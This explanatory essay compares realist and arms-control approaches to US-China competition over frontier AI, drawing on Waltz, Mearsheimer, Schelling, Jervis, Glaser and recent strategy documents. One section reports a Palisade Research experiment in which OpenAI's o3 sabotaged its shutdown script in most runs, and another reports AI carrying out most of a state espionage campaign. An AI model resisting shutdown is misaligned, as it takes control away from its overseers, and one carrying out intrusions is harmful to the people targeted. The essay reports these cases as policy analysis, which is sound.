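# National interest or arms control: realist and cooperative strategies for AI security

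## The choice facing states: compete for AI or agree to limit it

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now concerns defence ministries as well as technology companies. Governments disagree about how to respond. They can treat it as a source of power, build as much of it as they can and try to keep it from their rivals. Or they can treat it as a danger they share with those rivals and agree to limit it, roughly as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit some of their nuclear weapons. The choice matters most for the United States and China, the main competitors.

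Both courses draw on older theory. Competing for AI draws on realism, a family of theories that explains what states do by their pursuit of security and power. Agreeing to limit AI draws on arms control theory, which American strategists worked out around 1960 as they tried to live with a nuclear-armed enemy. The founders of arms control theory did not treat the two approaches as opposites, although much of the public argument about AI does.

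### Why governments want frontier AI

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, describes a race for global dominance in AI. The reasoning is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reprints this reasoning with comments by the center's researchers.

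In *AI and Grand Strategy*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen cite a 2023 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. Such forecasts are imprecise, and this one is old for this field. They also cite a JPMorgan report that capital spending on AI contributed 1.1 percent to American economic growth in the first half of 2025, more than consumer spending did. That figure reflects the building of data centres rather than any gain from using the models, but a government seeking growth will still notice it.

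The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) places AI among the technologies that "will decide the future of military power". Some of the expected gains are mundane. Lonergan and Jensen expect AI to let armed forces replace some personnel with machines, and point to uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters.

Cyber operations offer more dramatic evidence. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, describe two disclosures by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. In November 2025 the company reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. Only about four of the intrusions succeeded, but how little of the work needed people would impress a defence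 ministry. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for twenty-seven years.

Governments also invest in AI because they don't know how the technology will develop. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) lists AI among technologies whose security implications and timelines remain uncertain, and argues for leading in them partly so that no breakthrough catches the United States by surprise. This motive is defensive, but a rival that sees the data centres being built can't easily tell it from an offensive one.

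### What it takes to build

Dodge and Hochberg name the things over which states compete as computing time, model weights, engineering talent and electricity. (They disclose that an AI model largely wrote the section of their paper in which the list appears. The list itself is fairly standard, though Lonergan and Jensen would add data.)

Compute is the computing power, mainly from advanced chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Its supply chain runs through few countries. Lonergan and Jensen note that firms in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan have expertise in making advanced chips that the United States cannot easily bring home. That gives Washington and its allies something to withhold from China, but China can also hurt them by restricting materials that the hardware needs. It controls 98 percent of the world's gallium supply and 90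 percent of rare earth processing. During a trade dispute with the United States, it imposed export controls on critical minerals, then retreated from them.

Model weights are the numbers that store what a trained model has learned. Copying them takes almost none of the enormous compute needed to produce them, so anyone who obtains the file and has enough chips to run it can use the model without paying to train it. Thieves can copy in an afternoon a model that took a company a year to make, and some developers publish their weights for free. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released such an "open-weight" model, R1, and according to Dodge and Hochberg, firms as different as Microsoft and Huawei had built it into their own products within days or weeks.

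Talent means the researchers and engineers who know how to turn chips and data into a working model. Because they can move between countries, Lonergan and Jensen count restrictive immigration policy as a disadvantage for American AI. Electricity is much harder to move, and the White House concedes in its AI plan that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. The White House treats this as a threat to its whole AI programme.

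Private companies, not governments, build the leading models. Lonergan and Jensen put 2025 investment at $100 billion for Amazon, $85 billion for Google and $72 billion for Meta, each more than the national security budgets of most states. The nuclear powers owned their arsenals, but a government that wanted to limit frontier AI would have to make a promise on behalf of companies and then make them keep it. American firms lead in the strongest models and in the hardware that runs them, while Chinese firms are behind but strong in open-weight models. The value of the American lead is disputed.

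### Realism and the national interest

Realists start from anarchy, which here means that no government above states can enforce agreements between them, not that the world is chaotic. A state injured by a broken treaty cannot turn to a court backed by police, as a company can over a broken contract, so it has to decide for itself how to respond and whether it is strong enough to do so.

Anarchy leads to self-help, meaning that each state is responsible for its own survival because it can't count on anyone else to secure it. W. Julian Korab-Karpowicz's *Political Realism in International Relations*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the idea to Thucydides, the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. Thucydides thought the growth of Athenian power, and the fear this produced in Sparta, caused the war more than the quarrels just before it. It is easy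 to see why the story appeals to people who write about the United States, China and AI, since Athens' growing ability to attack was enough to frighten the Spartans, without proof that it meant to.

The national interest is what a state needs for its own security and prosperity, as its own government judges it. Under anarchy, each state is free to define its interests, and it can define them badly. Korab-Karpowicz, drawing on Thucydides, gives the example of Melos, a small island that Athens destroyed on the argument that the strong take what they can. Melos had posed no real threat, its destruction did not change the course of the war, and Athens later overreached in Sicily and lost. Twentieth-century classical realists such as Hans Morgenthau therefore valued prudence highly, by which they meant judging an action by its likely political consequences, and did not believe that reason of state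 justifies every action.

Realists agree that a state should look after itself, but they disagree about whether it becomes safer by gaining as much power as it can or just enough to be secure. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to move as fast as it can and to deny AI capability to China as broadly as possible. Lonergan and Jensen also reason from American security, but they think a strong Chinese AI industry matters only if it threatens the American homeland.

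Scholars usually contrast realism with liberalism (or idealism), which emphasises international norms, interdependence and cooperation. Racing for AI and pursuing arms control do not divide neatly into realist and liberal policies.

### Arms control as a branch of strategy

Most later writers adopted the definition of arms control in Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. Michael Krepon, a veteran of the field, quotes it in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). Schelling and Halperin call arms control an "enlargement on the scope of military strategy". They argue that it rests on recognising that a country and its potential enemy always have some military interests in common, even though others conflict. Both sides have an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the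 violence if war comes anyway.

Arms control is an agreement between potential enemies to limit the weapons they build, hold or use. The parties need not trust each other or share any values, and friendly states would have little need for it.

Other strategists of the time were, if anything, more hard-headed. Krepon also quotes Henry Kissinger, then writing as a theorist, who wanted arms control to keep the two sides' retaliatory forces in balance, not to eliminate them. He thought both sides should try to make those forces invulnerable so that neither could hope to gain by striking first. Arms control of this kind may leave many weapons in place. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same period, suggests that the level of armament may not have to fall at all. Donald Brennan, who edited another of the founding volumes, proposed that an agreement should reduce the hazards of existing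 armament policies by more than the risk the controls themselves introduce. That risk includes the danger that the other side will cheat.

The arms control tradition of Schelling and Halperin conflicts with some versions of realism over the assumption that international politics is zero-sum, so that whatever one state gains another loses. A set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides lists this assumption as part of the core of realism, along with statism, survival and self-help. Schelling and Halperin can accept the other three, but they have to reject this one because states in a purely zero-sum contest have nothing to agree about. A nuclear war that destroys both sides is the obvious counterexample, and a realist who cares about survival has every reason to cooperate to avoid it.

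States do not stop competing when they negotiate. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, John Maurer points out that they often use arms control talks to advance their own competitive agendas.

It is less clear whether any of this applies to AI. The definitions of 1961 concern weapons, while AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to apply to AI the methods of counting and capping that suited arsenals, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. This is a serious objection to counting models but a weaker one to counting chips. Their own preferred policy, strict export controls, depends on governments being able to track chips, although monitoring one's own exports is much easier than inspecting a rival's data centres.

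### From denial to binding limits

Between an unrestricted race and a treaty lie several policies, which differ mainly in how much they ask of the rival.

Under a strategy of denial, a state keeps the inputs to AI out of its rival's hands, for instance by barring exports of advanced chips. This doesn't require the rival's consent, but it does require the consent of allies, since no country controls the chip supply chain alone. Deterrence depends on the rival believing a threat. In the nuclear case, the threat was retaliation. For AI, some strategists have proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

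A common protocol is a rule or procedure that rivals each agree to follow, such as a hotline for incidents, and it leaves both free to build whatever they like. A hotline would also count as arms control under the broad definitions of 1961, but the distinction is useful because a government can accept a protocol without giving up any capability. Binding limits do require governments to give up capability. They might cap the compute that goes into a single model or forbid certain military uses. Each party would then want verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether the other is keeping the agreement, and this may expose secrets that neither wants the other to see.

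A government can compete and cooperate at the same time, for example by restricting chip exports while running a hotline. But the policies affect each other in ways that are hard to predict. Export restrictions might give the lagging side a reason to bargain, or they might convince it that any limit the leader proposes is a way of preserving the leader's advantage. Dodge and Hochberg have the opposite suspicion, that China favours international limits on AI because it is behind and wants to slow everyone else down.

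### What Washington and Beijing have put on paper

The American AI plan of July 2025 is mostly competitive. Its three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. The administration wants private companies to innovate with less regulation and allies to build on American chips and models. The plan describes denying compute to foreign adversaries as a matter of geostrategic competition and national security, and it promises to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that discuss AI rules. One section covers testing frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but the United States would run these tests at home with its own developers. Michael Depp, one of the CNAS commentators, thought the plan's scepticism about multilateral rules was newer in tone than in substance,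 since earlier administrations had also resisted enforceable rules from bodies like the United Nations.

Three days later the Chinese government published what may have been its answer. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) describes AI as an "international public good", treats the United Nations as the main channel for governing it, and includes respect for national sovereignty as a principle throughout. Its thirteen points include risk assessment, sharing information about safety threats and joint work on emergency response. They also include open-source development, help for poorer countries and the removal of technology barriers, which would suit a country that American chip controls aim to hold back.

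The plan mostly offers cooperation in spreading AI. It does not cap compute or capability or mention military AI, so it is far from arms control as Schelling and Halperin understood it. China's National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued a further plan in July 2026. According to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), it takes a similar approach, covering data, access to computing power, open-source communities and training.

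The broader American strategy documents focus less on dominance than the AI plan does. The National Security Strategy of November 2025 makes protecting core national interests the administration's "sole focus". One of those interests is that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, should "drive the world forward". The strategy calls this approach "flexible realism", though a page earlier it describes the president's policy as realistic without being "realist". It also rejects global domination as an American goal and promises to prevent anyone else from achieving it. This is balance-of-power language, and it fits awkwardly with the race for global dominance in AI that the AI plan set out four months earlier. The administration may see no conflict if it regards dominating a technology as different from dominating other countries, but Chinese planners have little reason to rely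 on that difference.

The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), issued in January, keeps to the same balance. The department promises "hardnosed realism" and a strong military defence along the island chain off China's coast. It also disclaims any wish to dominate, strangle or humiliate China, and commits to common protocols with the Chinese military, in the form of a wider range of communications to avoid clashes and calm them when they happen.

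The White House's August 2026 science and technology strategy contains the clearest official statement that restraint can serve competition. In it, the White House argues that in some areas "cooperative mutual restraint" can deny rivals an advantage and save American resources for higher priorities, while the United States stays ready to compete if the other side breaks its word. This argument is consistent with Schelling and Halperin's view of arms control. The strategy's examples are the long-standing bans on chemical and biological weapons and the rule against placing weapons of mass destruction in space. The strategy lists AI elsewhere, among the fields in which the United States intends to hold a competitive advantage.

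## The realist argument for putting the national interest first

Realists who oppose limits on AI rarely set out their reasoning step by step, but most of them seem to rely on something like this:

1. No authority enforces the promises that states make to each other.
2. A state can't be certain of a rival's intentions, and those intentions can change.
3. AI adds greatly to a state's power.
4. If a rival gains more than one's own state does, the difference is therefore a threat.
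5. Agreements bind states that obey the law more tightly than states that cheat.
6. So a state should build its own lead and accept only limits that favour it.

Theorists developed the parts of the argument about anarchy, intentions and relative gains long before frontier AI existed. The claims about AI's power and about cheating are empirical, and someone could accept all of the theory and still doubt them.

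### Why states don't rely on promises

Hans Morgenthau, whose *Politics Among Nations* was for decades the standard realist text, held that statesmen think in terms of interest defined as power, and he traced this to a will to power. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), dropped the will to power and assumed that states want only to survive in a self-help system. On Waltz's account, two governments that don't want to dominate anyone could still end up in an AI race.

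In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), John Mearsheimer explains competition between states using five assumptions: states live in anarchy, have some means of hurting each other, can't be sure what the others want, wish to survive, and think strategically about how to do so. None of these assumptions alone makes a state aggressive, but together they make states fear each other, rely on themselves and seek as much relative power as they can get, because the strongest state is the hardest to attack. States can't count on a peaceful neighbour staying peaceful, since a new leader or crisis can change what it wants. Mearsheimer's *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026) still describes great-power competition as endemic to the modern system of industrialised states.

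This kind of uncertainty is easy to find in AI. Neither Washington nor Beijing can tell from the outside what a data centre will be used for in three years, and its owner may not know either. Dodge and Hochberg instead base their argument on China's intentions, which they consider already clear. They think the Communist Party wants a different world order and is planning an invasion of Taiwan, and they dismiss the 2026 National Defense Strategy's hope of a "decent peace" with China as lacking substance. This gives them a stronger case for racing than Mearsheimer's theory does, but a more fragile one, because it depends on their reading of one government's intentions.

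The main academic objection is that cooperation under anarchy is hard but possible. Robert Keohane, the best known of the liberal institutionalists, accepted that states are selfish and that nobody governs them. He and his colleagues modelled the states' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two states does best if it cheats while the other keeps its word, so both cheat, and both end up worse off than if they had kept the agreement. Rules can change this calculation. If the two sides expect to deal with each other again, a state that cheats risks losing future benefits. Linking issues lets the victim retaliate on a different issue, and monitoring gives it early warning of cheating. Standing rules also make each new deal easier to negotiate.

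Mearsheimer replies that such institutions mostly reflect the existing balance of power and have little effect of their own. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, ask why major states would then invest in them. Mearsheimer's explanation is that American policymakers dislike realism and prefer the institutionalist view. This fits poorly with his assumption that states think strategically about their survival.

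The realist's better reply is that security differs from trade. A government cheated in a trade deal loses money and can retaliate the next year, but one cheated in a military agreement may lose a war and with it the chance to retaliate. How far this applies to AI depends on whether a few months of secret progress could give the cheating government a decisive advantage.

### AI as a source of power

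In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026) expects AI to reorder the factors that determine global military power, and thinks much will depend on whether the United States and Europe can reverse the decline of their defence and industrial sectors. Dodge and Hochberg go a little further and treat independent, cutting-edge AI as essential to being a great power. After Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos Preview, they argue that one private firm can generate offensive cyber capability on a scale that states cannot match.

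Technological superiority doesn't always win wars, though. The United States was far richer and better armed than the Taliban, but it still withdrew from Afghanistan in 2021. Most wars are limited. Governments commit only part of their resources to them, so political will matters at least as much as equipment. A realist can accept this and still argue that the contest with China is different, because there a government most fears a large war, or the threat of one, and a technological gap could be fatal in a large war.

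*The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) makes a different objection, that the contest has no single finish line or victor because the United States and China are not converging on the same path to AI leadership. This weakens the rhetoric of winning more than it weakens the realist premise. A state can benefit from being ahead without a finish line, just as it can benefit from having a larger economy even though economic competition never ends.

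The premise that AI adds greatly to power is probably the easiest to accept, but it doesn't lead only to racing. Charles Ferguson accepts it but also worries about what AI will do to arms control, nonproliferation and counterterrorism. People who want to limit AI usually start from the belief that it is powerful.

### When a rival's gain is a threat

A government weighing an agreement can consider how much it gains, or how much it gains relative to the other side. Economists usually assume that people care about their own gain. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that states under anarchy must also consider relative gains, and that the liberal institutionalists had misunderstood realism by leaving this out.

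Grieco put the idea in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is what the state gains, W is what its partner gains, and k measures how much the state minds a gap between them. U is what the deal is worth to the state after accounting for that gap. Suppose an agreement to share AI research would be worth 10 units to the United States and 14 to China. If k is 0, the United States values the deal at 10 and signs. If k is 1, the value drops to 6. If k is 3, the value is −2, and the United States refuses the deal even though it would gain 10 units. Grieco expected k to be larger between enemies than between friends, but never zero.

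Mearsheimer thinks states cannot confine their worry about who gains more to military matters, because military strength depends on economic strength. He cites studies that found the same worry among allies. Stephen Krasner found that states negotiating over international communications hardly cared about cheating but cared a great deal about who gained more. Michael Mastanduno found the same concern in American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Mearsheimer admits that commercial motives may explain some of this. Still, if the United States worried about Japan's gains in these industries, it will presumably worry about China's gains in AI.

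Dodge and Hochberg apply this reasoning to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025. They compare it to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision, and point out that some of the technology and trained people later ended up in weapons programmes. They expect China's organisation to spread AI to China and its allies while slowing the leader down. The comparison works fairly well against the technology-sharing parts of China's plans. It has little bearing on a cap on what both countries may build, because a cap would not involve sharing technology.

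Political scientists have also disputed that relative gains matter everywhere. Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that they impede cooperation between two states, but less so when more states compete. Among many states of similar size, falling behind one is less dangerous because a state can form a coalition with others. He concluded that relative gains can't support the realist critique of cooperation in general, though they may matter when a few states dominate.

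Mearsheimer objects that few systems in history have fit Snidal's argument. Past multipolar systems usually had five or six great powers, often very unequal ones. He also objects that Snidal's formal model has the parties share the gains equally, which more or less assumes the problem away.

Snidal's result mostly supports the realist argument when applied to AI. According to *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026), the United States and China employ 70 percent of the world's top machine learning researchers and have 90 percent of its computing power. This is close to the two-state case, in which relative gains do the most harm to cooperation. In the wider system, according to India's World, Mearsheimer expects China, Russia and the United States to remain the three great powers for the next fifty years. That is still few enough for relative gains to matter.

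Snidal also argues that, even between two states, relative gains matter much less if the underlying situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. Some AI risks may not be prisoner's dilemmas. If neither government wants a chatbot to help terrorists with biological weapons, neither gains anything by secretly allowing it, and it matters little who benefits slightly more from preventing it. A ceiling on the size of models is different because each side would be tempted to exceed it in secret.

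Robert Powell, whose work Mearsheimer discusses, proposed another exception, that states worry less about relative gains when military technology would inflict heavy losses on an attacker. Nobody yet knows whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. A model that finds thousands of software flaws can help fix them or exploit them, and the advantage may go to whoever gets the model first. Mearsheimer doubts the exception would help much in any case. Nuclear weapons strongly favoured defence once both superpowers could destroy each other, and the two still competed intensely.

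### Gray's paradox and the fear of cheating

Colin Gray, a British-born strategist who influenced American defence policy for decades, thought arms control was useless between the states that most needed it. A contributor to the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF (2022) quotes him as saying that it "works best when least needed". In *House of Cards*, Gray (1992) called this the arms control paradox. He argued that the more strongly two nations are inclined to fight, the less they want serious limits on their weapons, so agreements are possible only between friends, where they are unimportant.

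In *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2020), Keith Payne explains the reasoning behind the paradox. Gray believed that political relations and strategic culture, meaning the habits of thought about war that a country gets from its history, drive both armament and the prospects for limiting it. He thought arms control becomes easy once hostility ends, but that negotiating over weapons doesn't end hostility. Payne notes that Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who did not oppose treaties, came to a similar view about cause and effect.

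One weakness in Gray's argument is that, as Schelling and Halperin saw, bitter enemies can still share an interest in avoiding war, and their interest in avoiding an accident may even be greatest when relations are worst. It is also hard to think of a treaty that would count against his paradox. If a treaty fails, Gray can say the rivalry made it impossible, and if it holds, he can say relations must have improved enough to make it unimportant. Gray would have pointed to the history, but whether the nuclear record supports him depends on particular treaties.

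Mearsheimer, though a pessimist, disagrees with Gray here. He cites the Cold War arms control agreements as examples of cooperation between rivals, and explains that rivals can make deals that roughly reflect the distribution of power and satisfy their concerns about cheating. Offensive realism therefore doesn't imply that arms control must fail.

Dodge and Hochberg apply Gray's argument to AI and make the clearest recent case against AI arms control. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, which Payne co-founded, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. Like Gray, they begin with politics. They argue that states compete over technology because they want different things, so an agreement about the technology does not address the cause of the competition.

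They also argue that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to break the rules. American companies would largely obey a treaty because courts would make them, while Communist Party members would make sure that China did not. As precedents, they cite German rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under the nuclear agreements. In their view, China would join an agreement only if its leaders expected a comparative advantage from it, and the chance of a treaty really limiting advanced AI work in autocratic states is "essentially zero".

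Realists also think nobody could verify compliance with an AI arms control treaty, because a model can switch from harmless work to an attack without any change that an inspector could see, and companies' trade secrets would hinder closer inspection. They therefore recommend that the United States act alone, by developing AI quickly and imposing export controls.

They are wrong to accuse both the American and the Chinese AI plans of July 2025 of treating AI as a class of weapons to count and cap, since neither plan proposes a cap. But the asymmetry they describe is real in one respect, because journalists, courts, Congress and disgruntled employees could expose or stop an American violation, and a Chinese violation would face much less of this scrutiny.

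Their own evidence weakens the contrast, however. They report that OpenAI's models remained available to Chinese customers through Microsoft's cloud service after OpenAI had nominally banned the region. American firms evidently don't always carry out American policy, even when it concerns China. Governments can also leave agreements openly, as the United States did in 2002 when it withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences. The withdrawal was legal, and Payne approves of it, but a rival that had planned around the treaty would still have had to change its plans. Chinese officials may reasonably wonder how long the United States would stay in a new agreement.

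A realist could answer that open withdrawal at least gives warning. This is a good answer, and it shifts the question from the character of the two regimes to how quickly each could detect a violation and respond. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a longer study published a month after her paper with Hochberg, Dodge (2026) blames American negotiators for assuming that adversaries think as they do and will comply, but she doesn't call for an end to negotiation. She wants a designated team to challenge such assumptions before Washington signs anything.

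### Who decides what the national interest is

Some people in the AI industry hold a more hopeful version of the argument, known as AGI realism. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will be decisive for national security. He concluded that the United States must build it first and use its lead to impose safety rules on everyone else. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has also argued that a temporary American lead might become a lasting one.

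AGI realism wrongly treats American security and international security as the same thing. A large American lead might protect the United States from China and still make the world more dangerous, for instance if China took greater risks to catch up. A lead also does not guarantee that other countries will follow American rules. In the 1990s the United States was about as dominant as any modern state has been, but it could not prevent India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. If persuasion failed, Washington would have to impose its AI rules by threatening force, which is a questionable way to make the world safer.

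A strict realist can accept much of this, because realism doesn't assume that what is good for one state is good for all, and Mearsheimer expects states that neglect their own power to suffer for it. It is a harder problem for AGI realists, who defend the American lead as the way to keep everyone safe. Even a strict realist has a problem if the danger is an AI system that its developers can't control, since having built the system would do little to protect a country from it.

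Another difficulty is that private firms build frontier AI and profit from it. Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between the superpowers and one between a handful of companies. The companies can cite the superpower race to oppose regulation. Leading the Future, a political action committee supported by the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that AI rules would help China gain superiority. It raised more than $125 million in a year.

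In May 2026 President Trump postponed an executive order on voluntary government review of new models, saying that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want anything to get in the way. Niall Ferguson cites press reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, had opposed the order. Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June, which asks some companies to submit powerful models for review thirty days before release. Ferguson also cites a poll in which 76 percent of Americans thought AI needed regulation, though voters can misjudge the national interest, as can people with a financial stake in the outcome.

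The China argument may still be true, since a company can profit from a policy that is also good for the country, as arms manufacturers sometimes did in the Cold War. But the theory has a gap. Waltz and Mearsheimer treat the state as a single actor that knows its interest, so they offer little help when a firm's interest conflicts with the country's. By Dodge and Hochberg's own standards, the two conflict when a firm sells AI to Chinese customers through an American cloud. A useful test for any policy defended in the name of the national interest is whether officials would still want it if no American company stood to gain.

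### A limit that costs the leader something

Suppose the United States is ahead, and the two governments consider a ceiling on the largest AI models. The ceiling would reduce the US advantage but also lower the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both countries. Should a realist accept it?

If both sides strictly followed the rule of accepting only favourable limits, they could never agree on anything, because no limit can improve both sides' relative positions. Mearsheimer's standard is looser. He thinks a state should make sure it does better than its partner in any agreement, "or at least no worse", which leaves room for a deal that preserves the existing balance.

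The ceiling in this example fails even the looser standard, since the United States gives something up. Grieco's formula allows a finer judgement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lower risk is worth 20 units to each country and the advantage the United States gives up is worth 5. Washington then gains 15 and Beijing 20. The deal is worth 15 − 5k to Washington, which should accept if k is below 3. A government that cared only about its relative position would refuse, even though refusing would leave its own country in greater danger.

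If k is 1, an honest agreement is worth 10 to the United States, but one that China breaks is worth minus 15, assuming that the risk stays as high as before, the United States loses its 5 units and China gains 5. The United States should therefore sign only if it is more than 60 percent confident that China will comply. If inspectors catch the cheating early, so that the United States loses only 1 unit and China gains only 1, the required confidence falls to about 23 percent. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, reached the same general conclusion using the prisoner's dilemma. He found that cooperation becomes more likely when being exploited does little harm and mutual failure to cooperate does a lot.

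Much therefore depends on how large the shared danger is, and Dodge and Hochberg's argument has some trouble on this point. They describe a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, checked whether models would let themselves be shut down. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it wasn't told to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was. These contrived runs don't show that a catastrophe is coming. But Dodge and Hochberg take them seriously enough to call finding some control over the spread of advanced AI "incredibly important", yet they recommend going as fast as possible. They never explain how speed would make the leader's own models safer. An AI model largely wrote this part of the paper, which may be why the passage fits so badly with the rest.

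The best realist answer would be that a lead gives a country time. A country that is two years ahead can use one of those years for safety testing without China's permission. That is a reasonable argument for having a lead, but not for racing at full speed, which uses up that time. A lead also would not protect against an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

Haro Karkour (2026), in *Public intellectual and the prison of theory*, complains that Mearsheimer tells states what survival requires but gives policymakers little guidance on handling the consequences. The complaint seems fair in this case. In Mearsheimer's theory, states seek relative power only as a means to survival, so a government that believed the danger from AI was great enough would have a realist reason to give up some of its lead. Niall Ferguson, who does not oppose American power, already thinks the danger justifies a détente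 built on AI arms control.

The United States might not have to give up much. A ceiling that preserved the American lead could meet Mearsheimer's standard and still lower the risk. Beijing would then be the one with a realist reason to refuse, because it would worry about its own relative position.

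## Realists who favour restraint

In Mearsheimer's theory, offensive realism, states seek as much power over rivals as they can get. Defensive realists start from much the same assumptions, but they think a state is usually safest with enough power to defend itself, because seeking more provokes its rivals. Their advice can resemble a liberal's, but it doesn't require faith in international institutions or in the goodwill of other governments.

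### The security dilemma

The two camps disagree mostly about the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. John Herz coined the term in 1950, as the political scientist Charles Glaser recounts in *Fear Factor* (Foreign Affairs, 2024).

Jervis, who developed the idea in 1978, points out that householders can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbours, but states often can't protect themselves without threatening other states. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany built a large fleet too, the British foreign secretary complained that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain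 any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks he was half right. The German fleet was aimed at Britain, but the Germans knew that their colonies and trade were already at the Royal Navy's mercy. An American government that builds data centres so that China can't surprise it is in roughly Britain's position, because China may see the same data centres as a threat.

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. This includes both how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, which mostly affects arms races, and whether it is better to strike first or absorb the blow, which affects whether a crisis turns into a war. The second variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons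 and policies from defensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours, and what an aggressor buys reveals its intentions.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Europe before 1914 comes closest. | A milder security dilemma. Most of history comes closest. |
| **Offence and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Jervis offers only a hypothetical case. | Doubly stable. Europe before 1914 could have been like this. |

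Europe before 1914 appears twice because its leaders misjudged their own weapons. They expected a short war that the attacker would win, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Governments act on what they believe about weapons, and they may be just as wrong about AI, since no two countries with frontier AI have fought each other.

### How AI scores on the two variables

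Offensive AI is hard to tell from defensive AI because the technology is dual-use. A government could build a system that only repairs its own networks, but a rival would have to trust the government's claims about what else the underlying model could do.

It is harder to say whether AI favours offence. In cyber operations an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find many and then persuade thousands of organisations to install the repairs. But defenders can search their own source code before anyone else sees it, so it isn't clear which side gets more for each dollar. Timing looks like a worse problem, because a software flaw is useful to an attacker only until somebody fixes it, which gives a government with a stock of flaws a reason to use them early.

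Geography and nuclear weapons still matter more to a great power's survival than cyber operations. Glaser argues in Foreign Affairs that the security dilemma between the United States and China should be mild in most respects. The Pacific makes it virtually impossible for either to invade the other, and both have a second-strike capability, so they could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. AI would undermine that capability if it helped one side find the other's missile submarines or disable its command systems.

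The purpose of such research is also ambiguous. Jervis noted in the 1970s that even a state that only wanted to protect its own submarines had a reason to study how to hunt submarines, because it needed to know what its rival might be able to do.

AI probably belongs in the milder category for conquest, at least for now, but closer to the doubly dangerous one for cyber operations. It could become more dangerous without any breakthrough, because a government that merely expected its deterrent to fail within a few years would already have reason to act as if offence had the advantage.

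### Restraint as self-help

The subtitle of Glaser's 1994 article *Realists as Optimists*, "Cooperation as Self-Help", roughly summarises its argument. Glaser accepted Waltz's picture of a world without a central authority and added the security dilemma. Suppose a state that wants only security buys more weapons. The weapons make it stronger but also make its rival less secure, and an insecure rival may arm in turn and become harder to deter. The rival may also conclude that the buyer is "greedy", Glaser's word for a state that wants to expand for reasons other than security. If the harm from these reactions outweighs the protection the weapons give, the state has made itself less safe. In that case, a self-interested state would hold back or seek an agreement in which both sides do.

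Glaser's argument for restraint is conditional. In *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, Glaser (2003) lists military build-ups, restraint and international institutions as means to security, and expects a rational state to consider all of them. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser allows that a state's environment sometimes requires a build-up, in which case arming is its best policy even if it leads to war, but holds that arming harms the state when its environment doesn't require it.

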